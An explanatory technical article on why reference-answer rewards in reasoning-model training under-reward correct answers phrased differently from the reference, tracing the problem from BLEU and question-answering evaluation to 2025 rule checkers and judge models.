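# When correct reasoning ends in different words from the reference answer: under-reward and its corrections

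## How a reference answer becomes a reward, and where wording enters

Language models learn to reason partly by trial and error. A developer collects questions with one stored answer each, has the model work through them, and then makes the kind of work that ended in the stored answer more probable. This method compares the text of the model's answer with the stored one, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model that reasons correctly but phrases its conclusion differently can therefore receive too little reward, or none. Researchers in machine translation and question answering encountered this error long ago, and since 2025 it has returned as a practical problem in training models to reason.

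### Tokens, traces and scores

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times that of its second token given the first, and so on to the end.

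The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so one wording can gain probability only if others lose it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that synonyms therefore compete for probability. "USA", "United States" and "U.S. of A." name the same country, but a model spreads its probability over them very unevenly. A rare form like "U.S. of A." gets little, even when the model would almost certainly name the right country.

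Given a question x, a model that reasons before answering writes a response consisting of a reasoning trace z and then a final answer y. The dataset stores one reference answer, y*, for each question. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule assigns each response a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, written π.

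*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, made this method popular. Its R1-Zero model wrote the reasoning and the answer between separate tags. On mathematics problems, a rule-based program checked only the final answer, and the model earned a further reward for keeping the required format. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

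A reward means little on its own, since 0.3 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. DeepSeek-AI therefore sampled 16 responses to each question and scored each against its group:

advantage of a response = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

*OR Else* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, explains that this group-relative advantage is positive for a response that scores above the group's average and negative for one that scores below it. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Some later methods drop the division, and some leave a response's own reward out of the average it is compared with. In every version, the advantage depends on how a response compares with other attempts at the same question. A reward that is too low for all of them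 may therefore do no damage, while a smaller error that affects only some of them may do a lot.

### Two uses of a reference answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example of the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". Suppose a model reasons soundly and concludes, "Quantum physics is not deterministic."

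The obvious way to use the reference is to compare the model's answer with it. Exact match, the strictest comparison, gives a reward of 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. A rule checker is less strict. It extracts the answer, normalizes it and applies fixed rules, so "0.5" can count as "1/2". Gupta and Joshi (2026) use this pair in *Checking the Checkers* to show how plain string matching fails. Such rules work tolerably for numbers but not for free sentences. In the quantum physics case, Xiao and colleagues expect a typical rule checker to credit only "No" and give the full sentence zero. That would be a false negative, a correct answer that the reward treats as wrong. A false positive is a wrong answer that the reward treats as correct.

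When rewards are compared within a group, a false negative can train the model against a correct response. Suppose the reference answer is "No" and, of four responses, one ends in "No", two end in "Quantum physics is not deterministic." and one ends in "Yes". Exact match gives the first a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0. The average is 0.25, so before any rescaling "No" has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Training therefore discourages the two correct responses as much as the wrong one. A comparison by meaning would have given each of the three correct responses an advantage of 0.25 and "Yes" an advantage of −0.75.

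A reference answer can also provide a reward without a checker to compare it with the model's answer. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the model's reasoning trace, replace the model's answer with the reference answer, and use the probability the policy gives it, π(y*|x,z), as the reward. Their rationale is that good reasoning should make the right answer more probable. But if, after a sound trace, the policy gives "Quantum physics is not deterministic." a probability of 0.6 and the reference answer "No" a probability of 0.09, the reward is only 0.09. This fault is harder to notice than a checker's zero because nothing has rejected the answer outright.

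These two uses of a reference are closely related. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, note that the probability of the reference equals the expected reward under exact match. If the policy sampled many answers after the same trace, the fraction identical to the reference would approach π(y*|x,z). The reference-likelihood reward therefore removes the noise from sampling an answer, but like exact match, it gives no credit for correct answers worded differently from the reference.

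### Splitting the reward into correctness and wording

Let C be the reference's equivalence class, the set of all wordings that mean the same as the reference in the context of the question. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) use such classes to study multiple-choice tests in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a common test for membership, two-way entailment, in which two answers belong to the same class if each follows from the other. The test has to include the question, since "No" by itself asserts nothing. Even then, membership can be unclear. Xiao and colleagues count "No, quantum physics is not deterministic; it is probabilistic." as equivalent to "No", although strictly it adds a claim, because a theory could be non-deterministic without assigning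 probabilities.

A different valid answer is not an equivalent wording. If a question asks for an example of a theory that is not deterministic, the reference might name a theory of random genetic drift while the model writes "quantum physics." Both answers are right, but they differ in meaning, so the model's answer lies outside C.

The probability that the policy answers correctly in this sense after a trace z, in whatever words, is P(C|x,z). It is the sum of the probabilities of all members of C, the same addition by which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) obtains the probability of a meaning from the probabilities of sentences. Writing the reference word for word is one way of writing a member of C. Its probability is therefore the probability of landing anywhere in C, multiplied by the fraction of C's probability that sits on the reference wording:

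π(y*|x,z) = P(C|x,z) × wording share(z)

"Wording share" is a shorthand, not an established term. The identity follows from the definition of conditional probability, not from experiments. It holds only if the reference is correct and π(y*|x,z) is the probability of the complete answer, including its end marker. Without the marker, the probability of "No" would include the probability of "No one knows".

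Wiegreffe and colleagues subtract the same two quantities to measure how much probability goes to synonyms instead of the listed wording. The ratio is more convenient for comparing reasoning traces because it separates correctness and style into two factors. They also note that computing either the difference or the ratio requires listing every member of C, which hardly anyone can do, so the identity is more useful for reasoning about a reward than for calculating one.

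As a hypothetical example, trace A is good, and after it the policy answers correctly with probability 0.9. But the trace is written in full sentences, and only a tenth of that 0.9 falls on the bare word "No". Trace B is muddled, and after it the policy answers correctly with probability 0.3, but its style is clipped and half of the 0.3 falls on "No".

| Case | Trace | P(C) | Wording share | Reward | Advantage before rescaling |
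|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares differ | A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Shares differ | B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | +0.03 |
| Shares equal | A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | +0.03 |
| Shares equal | B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

Where the shares differ, the update makes the worse trace, B, more probable. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help, because it turns the advantages into −1 for A and +1 for B, which are as large as they would be if B were clearly better.

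With equal shares of 0.1, both rewards are a tenth of what they should be, but their order is right. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels this common factor, so the advantages are +1 and −1, exactly what the true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 would have produced. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also test the logarithm of the probability as a reward. The common factor then becomes a common constant, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average. The logarithm does not correct unequal shares, because the logarithm of 0.15 is still greater than that of 0.09.

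So differences in wording share between traces harm the ranking, while a low share alone does not. Trace A is three times as likely as trace B to lead to a correct answer, but B's wording share is five times A's. Because five is more than three, B ranks higher. If B's share were only twice A's, A would still rank higher, by a narrower margin.

A uniformly low share can still waste questions when the reward comes from sampled answers. Suppose all 16 responses in a group have traces like A. Each matches "No" with probability 0.09, so the chance that none does is 0.91 to the sixteenth power, or about 22%. When that happens, every reward and every advantage in the group is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question even though nearly every response was right. Using the probability itself as the reward avoids this particular problem.

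The policy can raise its reward by being right more often, but also by moving its answers towards the reference wording. If Trace A's share went from 0.1 to 0.2, its reward would double with no gain in correctness. Some of the training therefore goes into learning the dataset's style of wording. This may be tolerable. Where every reference is a single word or a number, the policy probably learns the style early, after which the shares are high everywhere and the problem fades. The wording is harder to learn when many people wrote the references in no consistent style.

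A model can word its answer to even one short question in many ways: in a training example from Xiao and colleagues, 16 answers about quantum physics took ten different forms. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the probability of a fixed wording also depends on what a model has read. They trained models from scratch on the same documents in different wordings, such as the original English and English translated into Spanish and back. They then gave the models multiple-choice tests that score each option by its probability. In their smallest models, with a billion parameters, replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy on a school science test by about 8 points. That figure overstates the effect, because the correct option could use the best of several paraphrases while each wrong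 option had a single wording. In a fairer comparison, every option used its best paraphrase, and a spurious gap between models with the same knowledge shrank from more than 2 points to less than 1. Open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters showed the same sensitivity to wording.

Training can also change the wording share substantially while correctness barely changes. *SanSi* (2026) trained a question-answering model with several different rewards. Under one of them, exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, while the proportion of answers that a grader counted as correct went from 37.0% to 37.5%. The answers had just become longer, averaging 5.5 words instead of 2.6. Under another reward, the model wrote, for example, "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". Dividing exact matches by correct answers gives a crude wording share for the whole test set, which fell from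 about 0.88 to about 0.26 under the first reward. This result and that of Janeiro and colleagues make it hard to assume that the share is constant, but neither measures its spread among traces for a single question, which decides the ranking.

### Where in the answer the loss falls

The reward is computed from every token of the reference answer, but a difference in wording affects some tokens more than others. A program feeds the reference into the policy after the trace and records the probability of each token. *GeneralThinker* (2026) writes the result as the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the question, the trace and the earlier tokens of the reference. The calculation doesn't use the words the policy would have preferred, so after an unexpected word in the reference, the policy predicts the next token as if it had written that word itself.

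The reference answer "No" can lose probability at two points. The policy may begin with "Quantum" instead, or it may write "No" and then continue with a comma and a full sentence instead of closing the answer. If "No" and the closing marker after it each had a probability of 0.3, their product would be trace A's reward of 0.09.

A longer reference shows the pattern better, so this example swaps the two wordings and makes "Quantum physics is not deterministic" the reference. A sound trace leads the policy towards a plain "No", and an unsound one leads it towards "Quantum physics is deterministic". The probabilities are again hypothetical, and the example omits the closing marker for simplicity.

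| Token of the reference | After the sound trace | After the unsound trace |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| physics | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| not | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| deterministic | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.075 | 0.067 |

After the sound trace, "Quantum" is improbable because the policy was about to write "No". Once "Quantum" is given, "physics" is almost certain and the rest of the sentence is easy to predict. "Quantum", the one token where the wordings differ, therefore accounts for about 89% of the loss, measured in logarithms. After the unsound trace, the opening words are probable, and the loss comes from "not", the token that carries the answer. The product of the token probabilities is nearly the same after both traces. A low probability on "Quantum" reduces the product just as a low probability on "not" does, although the first reflects a habit of phrasing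 and the second a mistake about physics. A reference that differs from the policy's phrasing in several places loses probability at each of them.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, show this concentration in a real response that put two options in the wrong order. When they fed in the reference answer after the response's reasoning, the probability dropped at the token where the correct order departed from the response's own. The low probability was deserved in that case, but correct reasoning that led to a synonym would produce the same drop where its wording departed from the reference. A single low probability therefore cannot distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one in different words.

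## 2002 to 2024: many correct wordings in translation, question answering and likelihood scoring

The problem appeared first in machine translation, because almost any sentence has many good translations. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed an automatic score to stand in for human judges, who could take weeks or months to evaluate a system. BLEU compares a machine translation with one or more professional reference translations. It calculates the proportions of the machine's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference, takes the geometric mean of the four proportions, and lowers the score if the output is too short.

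The IBM team allowed several references because good translations differ in word choice and word order. In one of their examples, an 18-word translation of a Chinese sentence about an army's obedience to its party matches 17 words when compared with three references together. Only "obeys" appears in none of them. Compared with each reference separately, the translation would match 12, 10 and 10 words. The number of references also changed the scores of whole test sets. A human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

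Papineni and colleagues knew that individual sentences would still lose points for valid wording, such as "East Asian economy" when every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected such losses to cancel out in comparisons of whole systems on a large test set, as long as the references came from translators with different styles. To check, they picked one of four references at random for each of 40 news stories, and their five systems (three programs and two human translators) kept the same ranking. They concluded that one reference per sentence might be enough, provided the references did not all come from the same translator. Extra references were expensive, and single-reference testing became the norm.

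### Paraphrasing the references

The losses cancel only if no system's wording is closer to the references than another's, which is again the condition of equal wording shares. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, showed that this condition failed for good English-to-German systems. Human translators tend to follow the source sentence's word order and structure, a style known as translationese, and BLEU favours systems that do the same.

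To correct this, they had linguists paraphrase the references by hand. In a pilot, the linguists changed little and the scores barely moved, so the team revised the instructions to ask for paraphrasing "as much as possible" without changing the meaning. The team then ranked 22 systems from a 2019 competition by BLEU and compared the result with the human ranking, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The standard reference gave a τ of 0.72, a second ordinary translation 0.76 and the paraphrased reference 0.79. Among the seven best systems, the one people rated highest came sixth with the standard reference and first with the paraphrase.

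The contrast was sharper for three systems built to differ in style. Two of them had been trained on additional German text and produced more natural German.

| | Basic system | With automatic post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

The paraphrased reference lowered every score by about two thirds or more and ranked the systems correctly, though by small margins. Many of the matches with the standard reference had been stock phrases. The four-word sequence that the competition's winner matched most often, counting punctuation marks as words, was the German for ", he said." With paraphrases, the most common matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". Adding paraphrased references to the ordinary ones helped less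 than replacing the ordinary ones. BLEU with two references of each kind reached only 0.75, because the ordinary ones still supplied most of the matches.

Hand-written paraphrases cost money, so Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, tried generating them automatically. They trained paraphrasing models on about 20 million English sentence pairs and added as many as 20 paraphrases to each reference, for translations into English from seven languages. The average correlation between BLEU and human ratings of the systems rose from 0.905 to between 0.92 and 0.93, while the average correlation for the best competing metric in each language was 0.985. Most of the gain came from the first paraphrase, and going beyond five brought no further improvement.

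Poor paraphrases were only part of the problem. On 500 German sentences, five human paraphrases per reference raised the correlation from 0.895 to 0.948, and the best automatic method reached 0.939. When Bawden and colleagues compared pairs of translations of single sentences, the human paraphrases corrected BLEU's ranking in 8.3% of comparisons and made a correct ranking wrong in 6.5%. BLEU gives credit for matching fragments, so a good paraphrase can also raise the score of a bad translation that shares fragments with it. Rewarding only complete answers avoids this problem. If "Quantum physics is not deterministic" joins "No" on the list of accepted answers, a wrong answer that shares four of its five words still gets no credit under exact match.

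Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Simulated Multiple Reference Training Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, changed how a translation model learns rather than how translations are scored. Ordinary training raises the probability of each word of the one reference. For each example, their method chooses with equal probability between doing this and using a paraphrase. To make the paraphrase, a paraphrasing model rewrites the reference one token at a time, drawing each token from its 100 most probable choices. At every step, the translation model learns to match the paraphraser's probabilities for all possible next tokens, so from "The tortoise beat the hare" it also learns to give some probability to other verbs and other openings.

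On 12 small datasets of 8,000 to 47,000 sentence pairs, this raised BLEU (here on a scale of 0 to 100) by 1.2 to 7.0 points. The largest gain was for Indonesian, from 5.3 to 12.3. When Khayrallah and colleagues generated one fixed paraphrase per sentence beforehand instead of sampling fresh ones, the gains were mostly smaller, and on two datasets the model did worse than with no paraphrases. The benefit also shrank as the data grew. For Bengali it was 3.7 points with 25,000 sentence pairs, 0.8 with 100,000 and a negligible 0.1 with 132,000. A large dataset probably already contains similar sentences with different translations, so paraphrases add less. Part of the gain on small datasets may also have come from the English that the paraphraser had learned elsewhere, and the experiments do not separate this from the effect of varied wording.

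### Aliases and equivalence classifiers

Answers to factual questions are shorter than translations, so listing their variants looks more feasible. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, give the example of a system that gets no credit for naming Apple's chief executive as "Tim Cook" because the reference is "Timothy Donald Cook". They looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of people, places and things, and accepted every alias listed there. For the TriviaQA dataset, they used aliases from Wikipedia. The average number of accepted answers rose from 1.7 to 13 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 1 to 14 on TriviaQA.

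Exact-match accuracy rose much less: from 49.9% to 54.7% on TriviaQA, from 34.9% to 36.4% on Natural Questions, and from 18.9% to 19.6% on SQuAD, whose questions people wrote while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph. The aliases recovered about 10%, 2% and 1% of the answers that exact match had rejected. These shares are low partly because most of the rejected answers were wrong, and partly because lists of names cannot help with an answer that is a phrase or a sentence. The gain was largest on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are names. The authors checked 50 recovered answers per dataset and judged at least 47 correct each time.

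Si and colleagues also trained with the aliases. Their system learned to find answers in passages, so adding aliases made more passages count as containing the answer. Accuracy, scored against the original single answers, rose by 0.9 points on Natural Questions and 0.1 on TriviaQA, and fell by 0.6 on SQuAD. Of 50 newly accepted training passages checked per dataset, 48 were correct for Natural Questions but only 31 for SQuAD, which explains the difference. For example, one SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club. The reference is "the people's club", but the database supplied the alias "Everton F. C.", which names the club without answering the question.

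Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, trained a classifier that takes the question into account, which a fixed list of aliases does not. They first collected more than 23,000 human judgments on SQuAD answers that did not match a reference. The raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the system's answer, and decided whether the answer could replace the reference without losing important information or adding anything misleading. They accepted 55% of the pairs, including some with no words in common, such as "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m". An answer can also be wrong despite sharing most of its words with the reference, as with "P is not equal to NP" when the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP".

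The classifier, BEM, is a small language model trained on about 9,000 of these judgments. It agreed with the raters on about 90% of new pairs, compared with 83% for the usual measure of word overlap, even with a tuned threshold. The next table shows results for three question-answering systems. The two right-hand columns, calculated from the others, give the additional answers accepted as a share of those that exact match had rejected.

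| System | Exact match | BEM | Human raters | Recovered by BEM | Recovered by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6% | 84.6% | 83.3% | 46% | 41% |
| XLNet | 88.6% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 65% | 71% |
| Luke | 89.8% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 71% | 68% |

These shares are far larger than the ones for aliases, but the tasks differ. These systems were given the right passage and were seldom wrong, so a larger share of their rejected answers were right. The table shows the same pattern between systems. People accepted two fifths of the rejected answers from BiDAF, the weakest system, and about 70% of those from the two stronger ones. As a system improves, wording accounts for a larger share of the answers that exact match still marks wrong. Exact match rejected these correct answers even though SQuAD's test questions have three references on average.

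BEM wrongly accepted some answers and wrongly rejected others. For BiDAF and Luke, it accepted slightly more answers than people did, so some of those acceptances must have been wrong. Its standard is also looser than equivalence in meaning, because Bulian and colleagues wanted to credit answers that improve on the reference. Their raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference was "HIV/AIDS". BEM was trained only on answers copied from a passage. In a small test with systems that write their own answers, it generally accepted added details, such as a middle name or a more exact date, whether or not they were supported. This weakness matters more when such verdicts are used to train a model, which began in 2025, when judge models were first used to supply rewards.

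### Dividing by the prior

Multiple-choice tests of large language models had a related problem. Researchers often computed the probability of each listed option as a continuation of the question and took the most probable one as the model's choice. The result therefore depended on how the test's author had worded the right option. Holtzman and colleagues, whose account of competing synonyms the previous section introduced, gave "computer" and "PC" as a typical pair. Suppose a question asks where someone would save a spreadsheet, and the options are "PC" and "office". The model might give "computer" a probability of 0.60, "office" 0.05 and "PC" 0.04. Although "computer" is a correct answer, it is not on the list, so "office" is taken as the model's choice.

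Their correction divides each option's probability by its prior, meaning the probability of the same words after a short cue that fits the task but leaves out the question:

score of an option = P(option | question) ÷ P(option | cue)

For one dataset the cue was "? the answer is:". If "office" has a probability of 0.01 after the cue and "PC" only 0.002, the scores are 5 and 20, and "PC" wins. The score measures how much the question raises an option's probability, so an unusual wording no longer puts an option at a disadvantage. With the largest GPT-3 model, of 175 billion parameters, the effect on accuracy varied a good deal:

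| Dataset | Highest probability | Divided by prior |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 63.3% |

Across 16 test sets and models of eight sizes, the correction was best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. The paper offers explanations for the failures. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, so their high prior was useful evidence that the division threw away. In HellaSwag, the wrong endings are often strange whatever comes before them.

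To show that competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed COPA. They measured how probable each reason made the words "the bar closed", rather than which reason best continues "The bar closed because". The model then always scores the same string, so no synonym can take probability from one option alone. In the original direction, "it was 3:30 AM" had a log-probability of about −20 and "it was 3 AM" about −16, a factor of roughly 55 between two nearly identical reasons. After the reversal, the two reasons scored the same. But the accuracy figures support the explanation less than this example does. Plain probability did better on the reversed test for four of the eight models, equally well for one and worse for three, including the largest.

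The correction would not repair the rewards described in the previous section. It can change the ranking of answers in a multiple-choice test because the answers are different strings with different priors. Training compares reasoning traces by the probability of a single string, the reference answer, after each trace. The reference's prior is the same for every trace, so dividing by it leaves the order of the rewards unchanged. Some later rewards subtract a fixed baseline, such as the reference's probability without any reasoning, which also leaves the order unchanged.

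### When competition cannot change the choice

Scores could improve after the division even if synonyms had not caused the low ones, so Wiegreffe and colleagues set out to measure the competition directly, as the probability that goes to unlisted synonyms of the options. For each option, they subtract the probability of the listed wording from the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning, then add up the differences. Nobody can compute this sum exactly without a full list of synonyms, but it cannot exceed one minus the total probability of the listed wordings.

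This leads to a simple test. Competition cannot have changed the model's choice if

1 − (total probability of the listed options) < P(first choice) − P(second choice)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if synonyms of "puddle" had all of that, they and "puddle" would total only 0.45, which is less than 0.55. In the spreadsheet example, the options have a combined probability of only 0.09. The remaining 0.91 is far larger than the gap of 0.01, so competition could easily have decided the outcome.

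The test also suggests a remedy, getting the model to put more probability on the listed wordings. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with six models on three multiple-choice datasets, showing the options and one or more solved examples in the prompt. With lettered options and a single example, the models put nearly all their probability on the listed answers. For models trained to follow instructions, two examples were enough to rule out any effect of competition on at least 95% of the questions.

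Accuracy did not reliably rise with the probability on the listed answers. For the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, accuracy and probability rose almost in step, with rank correlations of 0.98 or more on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. For OPT 30B and the smaller GPT-3 model curie, the correlation was −0.84, so accuracy tended to fall as the options received more probability. These models had learned only to predict text, and a prompt with a list of options may have been unfamiliar to them. Another experiment showed that a model can learn from the options which words to use and still know little about which answer is right. Showing the models the options without the question moved 67% of the probability onto the listed answers but raised accuracy by only about 6 points. Adding the question moved another 3% and raised accuracy by about 12 points.

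Dividing by the prior always helped when the prompt left out the options, but it generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models when the prompt included the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues also noted that the division penalizes any answer that is right for many questions, because such an answer rightly has a high prior. For models that follow instructions, they recommended showing the options and skipping the correction. That advice does not apply to training on open questions, where showing the model the reference wording would give the answer away.

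### Adding up the wordings a model produces

None of these methods computes the total probability of a meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* estimated it by sampling, in order to detect when a model is uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which grows as probability spreads over more answers. Entropy computed over strings can be high even when all the likely strings mean the same thing. The method therefore samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same, and adds the probabilities within each group.

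To group answers, a smaller language model applies the two-way entailment test to pairs of them, reading each answer together with the question. It compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group, which keeps the number of tests low. On 300 hand-labelled answers, the model's decisions were right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, a set of conversational questions.

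Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Adding the probabilities of the first two gives 0.9 for Paris, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If "Paris" is the reference, P(C) from the previous section is 0.9 and the wording share is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the idea on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten sampled answers per question. They measured how often a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where guessing would give 0.5. Entropy over meanings scored 0.79 and entropy over strings scored 0.69. A version that used only the share of samples in each group, without probabilities from the model, worked about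 as well.

The grouping can be too strict. Asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into separate groups and made the model appear uncertain. The classifier of Bulian and colleagues tended to make the opposite error with dates, accepting the more exact one even without support. Whether the stricter or the looser treatment is right depends on what the questioner wanted to know, which is not an input to either test.

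Semantic entropy uses no reference answer, so a model that is consistently wrong looks confident. Turning the method into a reward would require sampling several answers after each reasoning trace and counting how many have the same meaning as the reference. For the two hypothetical traces of the previous section, which led to correct answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, ten samples each would give an average of nine and three correct answers. If the grouping by meaning made no mistakes, the better trace would get the higher count more than 99% of the time, although the probability of the bare word "No" ranks it lower. A group of 16 traces would require generating 160 short answers for every training question and testing each one for equivalence.

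## 2025: checkers that reject correct answers, and judge models that test equivalence

Most developers who trained reasoning models in early 2025 ran a rule checker on the final answer in each response, which takes much less computation than sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. Several teams then measured how many correct answers these checkers rejected, and tried using a second language model to judge the answers instead.

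### Extract, normalize, compare

The prompt usually tells the model to put its final answer in a marked box so that a rule checker can extract it. The checker normalizes the answer and the reference, for example by removing spaces and writing all fractions the same way. It can then compare the two as strings, as numbers or, with algebra software, as expressions.

A correct answer can fail at any of these steps. The program may not find an answer written outside the box. Normalization removes only the differences that a programmer anticipated. The comparison usually ignores the question, even though whether two answers agree sometimes depends on it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about an angle whose reference answer was π/4. The checker rejected the model's answer of 45°, which is the same angle in degrees. In another case, the reference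 was "n choose 4" in binomial notation, and the checker rejected the same quantity written out as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

To find out how common this is, they drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected 8,000 model answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer as equivalent to the reference or not, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. Huang and colleagues then ran three widely used rule checkers on the answers from the strongest model, which had 32 billion parameters. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. In mathematics, every precision was at least 0.99. Recall was lower:

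| Rule checker | Mathematics, average of four sets | Hardest mathematics set | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Verl's program mostly matches strings, while the other two also interpret mathematical notation. Interpreting notation helped in both fields, but on general science even the best of the three rejected 42% of the correct answers. Precision there stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, so nearly all the mistakes were false negatives. Recall also fell as the answering models got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to strong models solving harder questions, whose answers are more complicated and can take more forms. Bulian and colleagues had found a similar pattern for ordinary question answering on SQuAD.

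In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and kept the 226,000 boxed answers that a program called Prime Verifier rejected. Two larger language models then rechecked each one, and the team counted an answer as correct only if both accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. The team checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The hand check doesn't measure how many correct answers the two models missed, because it covered only answers that both had accepted, so the true share may be higher.

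The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not comparable with the recall figures above, but it can be roughly converted to recall. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make a million. If Prime Verifier correctly accepted nearly all of the remaining 774,000 or so, its recall was about 0.9, close to what Huang and colleagues measured for similar programs.

The most common cause of these false negatives was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, such as "odd" where the reference was "Any odd number of participants". Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as "k < −5" for the interval from minus infinity to −5. The causes also included rounding, with "1.3%" accepted for "1.27%". Accepting rounded answers is a looser standard than equivalence in meaning, so a stricter one would lower the 38.5% somewhat. Recall also depends on how a developer configures the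 program. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites.

Xu and colleagues also trained two models with Prime Verifier on 5,000 difficult problems and had the larger models re-judge the responses. About 20% of all responses were false negatives. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct response for about half of the problems in a batch, while the larger models found none for only 35%. False negatives thus wasted about 15% of the problems, as described in the first section. This gap narrowed as training went on.

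### What a judge model reads and how it learns

A judge model takes over the comparison step, and sometimes the extraction as well. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a judge with 1.5 billion parameters for questions from physics, chemistry, finance and other fields. A program first extracts the short final answer from the response. The judge then receives the question, the reference and this answer, writes out its reasoning, and ends with "true" or "false". It can accept "4.9 N·m" for a reference of "4.9 J", since both units measure the work the question asks about. It can also accept a full sentence stating two partial pressures where the reference lists only the numbers.

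Ma and colleagues trained their small judge model to reproduce the decisions of a larger model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. While assembling their questions, they had Gemini write eight solutions to each one and decide which were correct. They trained a smaller model because running Gemini on every response during reinforcement learning would have cost too much.

Their reward still depended on wording, however. A response that passed the judge earned 1, minus 0.05 for each unit of difference in length between the answer and the reference, with the deduction capped at 0.5. The deduction was meant to discourage long-winded answers, but it also means a correct full sentence can earn half as much as a correct "No".

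Xu and colleagues trained a judge of the same size, TinyV, which receives the same three inputs but gives its verdict without reasoning first. Some of its training examples came from the rejected answers in their study. The rest were variants written by a larger model, such as the same number in another notation, which the larger models then labelled. The final set held 159,000 examples, half correct and half wrong. A version that reasoned first produced policies about as good, but training them took 54 hours instead of 19.

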